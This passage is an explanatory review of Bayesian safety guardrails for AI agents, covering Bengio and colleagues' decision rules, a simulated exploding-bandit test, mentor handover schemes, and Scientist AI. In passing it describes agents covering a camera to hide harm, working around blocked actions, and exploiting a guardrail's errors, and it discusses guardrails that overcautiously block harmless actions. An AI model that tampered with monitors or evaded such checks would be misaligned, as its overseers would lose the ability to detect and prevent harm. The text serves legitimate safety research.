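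Suppose the robot considers covering the camera, which is harmful under the first hypothesis (weight 0.03) and harmless under the second (weight 0.97). The posterior-predictive rule gives a risk of 0.03 and accepts the action if the limit is 0.05. The α rule with α = 0.02 keeps both hypotheses and blocks the action. Bengio and colleagues stress that the guardrail has to prevent the first instance of tampering. Once the camera fails to record a breakage, the data favour the wrong hypothesis, possibly by a lot.

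### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features, each either 0 or 1, that the agent can see. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determines which features add to the reward. Pulling an arm gives a reward equal to the number of those features it has, plus normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Because the same list applies to every arm, the agent can learn about the other arms from each pull. It starts with equal weights on all 1,024 possible lists and tends to choose arms that it expects to give high rewards.

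If the reward from a pull exceeds a threshold, the machine explodes and the episode ends. The threshold is roughly the average reward of the best arm in a typical episode, so an arm whose average reward equals the threshold explodes on half of its pulls. The most rewarding arms are the most dangerous, which Bengio and colleagues compare to a conflict between profit and safety. An episode lasts at most 25 steps and also ends if the guardrail blocks all ten arms.

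Each guardrail was tested for 10,000 episodes at several limits on the probability that a pull causes harm. One of them, the cheating guardrail, used the true harm probability, which shows what a perfect posterior could achieve. It had almost no explosions when the limit was low enough, but many when the limit was 0.1. The posterior-predictive rule had no explosions at low limits but many at higher ones. It generally earned less than the cheating guardrail.

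The results for the α rule depended strongly on α:

- When α was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward, even at the higher limits.
- When α was close to 1, it blocked very little and explosions were frequent. The extra risk increased the reward up to a point, but at a limit of 0.1 the episodes ended so early that the reward began to fall.
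- In between, it performed about as well as the posterior-predictive rule, sometimes with more explosions and less reward and sometimes the reverse.

The rule for independent data was about as cautious as the α rule with a small α, although its assumptions did not hold in this experiment.

A separate test of 10,000 episodes measured how often the α rule's bound was at least as high as the true harm probability. The agent chose arms at random, with no guardrail and no explosions. The theorem guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α/p, and for the larger values of α the observed frequency was well above this. The guarantee is weak because p is only 1/1,024 here. The guaranteed frequency is above zero only when α is below about 0.001, and it reaches 90 per cent only when α is below about 0.0001.

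The overall frequency also hides the errors that matter most. When α was large, the bound was usually too low for arms with a true harm probability of 0.5. The high overall figure came from less dangerous arms, where an overestimate does little for safety. One reason is that a large α leaves the guardrail with few hypotheses. At the start of an episode, when all the weights are equal, a guardrail with α = 0.1 keeps only ten of the 1,024.

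The experiment therefore supports the theorem's claim that a small enough α prevents harm, but it doesn't show that the α rule balances safety and reward better than the simple average. The experiment also uses a very small problem, for which a computer can calculate the posterior exactly.

### Small risks over many actions

Even the cheating guardrail had many explosions at a limit of 0.1, because the limit applied to each pull separately. Bengio and colleagues give the calculation in a footnote. If every action has a harm probability of 0.1, the probability of harm within 25 steps is

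1 − 0.9^25 ≈ 0.93.

A limit on the probability of harm from each action, like a limit on each state, still lets risk accumulate over an episode, and better knowledge of the constraint doesn't prevent this. Keeping the probability of an explosion during the whole episode below 5 per cent would require a limit of about 0.2 per cent on each pull.

A guardrail that updates its posterior can still do better than a fixed map of risky states. In the earlier hallway example, exactly one of the 20 tiles is off limits, so the first tile has a 5 per cent risk, which a limit of 5 per cent allows. If the robot crosses it and learns that it was permitted, the risk of each remaining tile rises to 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, and the guardrail stops the robot there. In general, if the predicted probability of harm at each step, given that no harm has occurred so far, is at most δ, the probability of harm within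 T steps is at most 1 − (1 − δ)^T. But without feedback on whether each tile was permitted, the guardrail does no better than a fixed limit on each tile and lets the robot cross the whole hallway.

Two actions that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. An AI assistant can read a private file or send an email without causing harm, but it leaks data if it emails the file's contents. *G-CARB* (2026) therefore judges harm over the whole sequence of executed actions and limits the expected harm per episode.

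### Overcaution and missed harm

Bengio and colleagues list overcaution first among their open problems. A simple theory can fit any amount of data and still classify harmless actions as harmful, and they have no bound on how much this would hamper the agent. Their theorems only limit the error of allowing harmful actions, so a guardrail that blocked every action would satisfy them.

Some overcaution is unavoidable when harmful and harmless behaviour look the same to the guardrail. Suppose a set of emails all look the same to it, half of them leak data, and the limit on the probability of a leak is 5 per cent. The guardrail can then let through at most 10 per cent of these emails, so it has to block at least 90 per cent of the harmless ones. *G-CARB* proves the general form of this result. Only better information would separate the two kinds, so changing the decision rule can't help.

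Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, shows that the exact trade-off between false alarms and missed harm follows from a classical theorem of statistics if the agent's proposals don't depend on what the guardrail blocks. In practice, they often do depend on it. For example, an agent that can't email a file may try to upload it instead. Ray points out that recordings of an agent without a guardrail may then not show how the agent and guardrail would behave together. The exploding bandit avoids this problem because the guardrail was active while the agent chose its arms.

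A stricter rule is easier to defend if the agent can do something useful when the guardrail rejects an action. Bengio and colleagues suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour, and *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) develops this idea. Its agent receives rewards between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for a very bad reward, −L. The agent hands control to a trusted mentor whenever the best value it expects falls to −1 or below. Suppose it expects a reward of 1 as long as nothing goes wrong, and −L from then on if something does. It then hands over control when the probability of the bad outcome reaches 2/(L + 1), which is 1 per cent for L = 199. The trigger therefore works much like the posterior-predictive rule, but it covers the agent's future and not only its next action.

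The agent also lets a mentor take over at random moments so that it can learn from what the mentor does. The probability that a takeover begins is 10 per cent at step 1,000 and 1 per cent at step 1,000,000. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent eventually does about as well as its best mentor at almost every step. They also prove that any new kind of event with a simple enough description happens first while a mentor is in control. So in theory the agent can be cautious and still be useful. The result again assumes that the true environment has positive prior weight, and the agent is an idealisation that no computer can run exactly.

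*CIVeX* (2026) takes the worst case over a short list of causal models, without weighting them. It is designed for AI agents that perform operations such as restarting a service or changing a database. It allows an action only if a statistical lower bound on the action's benefit is at least zero under every model on the list. If the true model is on the list, a harmful action has to pass that model's test, so the probability that an action is both harmful and executed is at most the error rate of a single test, however many models there are. This probability is measured over all proposed actions, so the share of executed actions that are harmful can be higher. If the error rate is 5 per cent and it executes only a fifth of the proposals, up to a quarter of the executed actions could be harmful.

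### From an assumed oracle to a trained one

The 2024 results all take the posterior as given. In a forum post introducing the paper (2024), one of its authors agreed with the likely objection that obtaining a Bayesian oracle to supply this posterior is the hard part. The post describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" rather than a formal proof of safety. A neural network would have to approximate the posterior, and the agent might learn to propose actions that exploit the network's errors.

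Current language models are not a ready substitute. *Latent Coherence* (2026) notes that their probability judgements have been found to violate simple rules, such as the rule that the probabilities of a statement and its negation must add up to 1. The posterior-predictive rule relies on the law of total probability. If a model violates this law, its risk estimate depends on whether the guardrail queries it about harm directly or under one hypothesis at a time.

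Bengio proposes a system called Scientist AI, which would estimate probabilities without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes how it could act as a guardrail by averaging the probability of harm over all plausible theories and interpretations of its instructions. According to the paper, this makes it possible to reject an action that is dangerous under only some of them. This works only if those interpretations have enough weight in the average. In the example with four hypotheses, an interpretation with weight 0.02 and a harm probability of 0.9 adds only 0.018.

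The most detailed version so far is in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). Its guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it, rather than withholding it, would raise the log-odds of harm by at least a set threshold. The log-odds are ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of harm. An answer that raises this probability from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent increases the log-odds by 0.69, while one that raises it from 10 to 11 per cent increases them by only 0.11. With a threshold of 0.5, the guardrail would withhold the first answer and release the second, although the second adds ten times as much to the probability of harm. The comparison assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may be false in an emergency.

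Bengio, Richardson and colleagues set a separate limit for the whole deployment, because many answers that are acceptable individually could add up to a large risk. If the increases in log-odds were additive, 1,000 answers that each contributed 0.01 would raise a harm probability of 0.01 per cent to 69 per cent. They say that a real deployment would require establishing how the increases combine. They suggest dividing a total budget among the answers, as planners do with the union bound, but leave the details to future work.

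Their main theorem concerns a different danger from the one in the 2024 paper. It bounds the probability that training produces a predictor that underestimates harm in a coordinated way across many questions. The bound is the product of how common such predictors are at the start of training and how much training can favour them. Neither quantity can be computed directly in practice. The theorem also measures safety by the posterior's estimate of harm, so it doesn't provide the bound on harm under the true hypothesis that the 2024 paper sought. It also doesn't cover mistakes that result from too little data or computing power.

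*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio co-leads, says that this design has no trade-off between accuracy and safety. Even if that is right about the predictor, the guardrail still has to turn a probability into a decision. A perfectly accurate posterior would give the action in the table a harm probability of 0.046, and somebody would still have to decide whether that is low enough.
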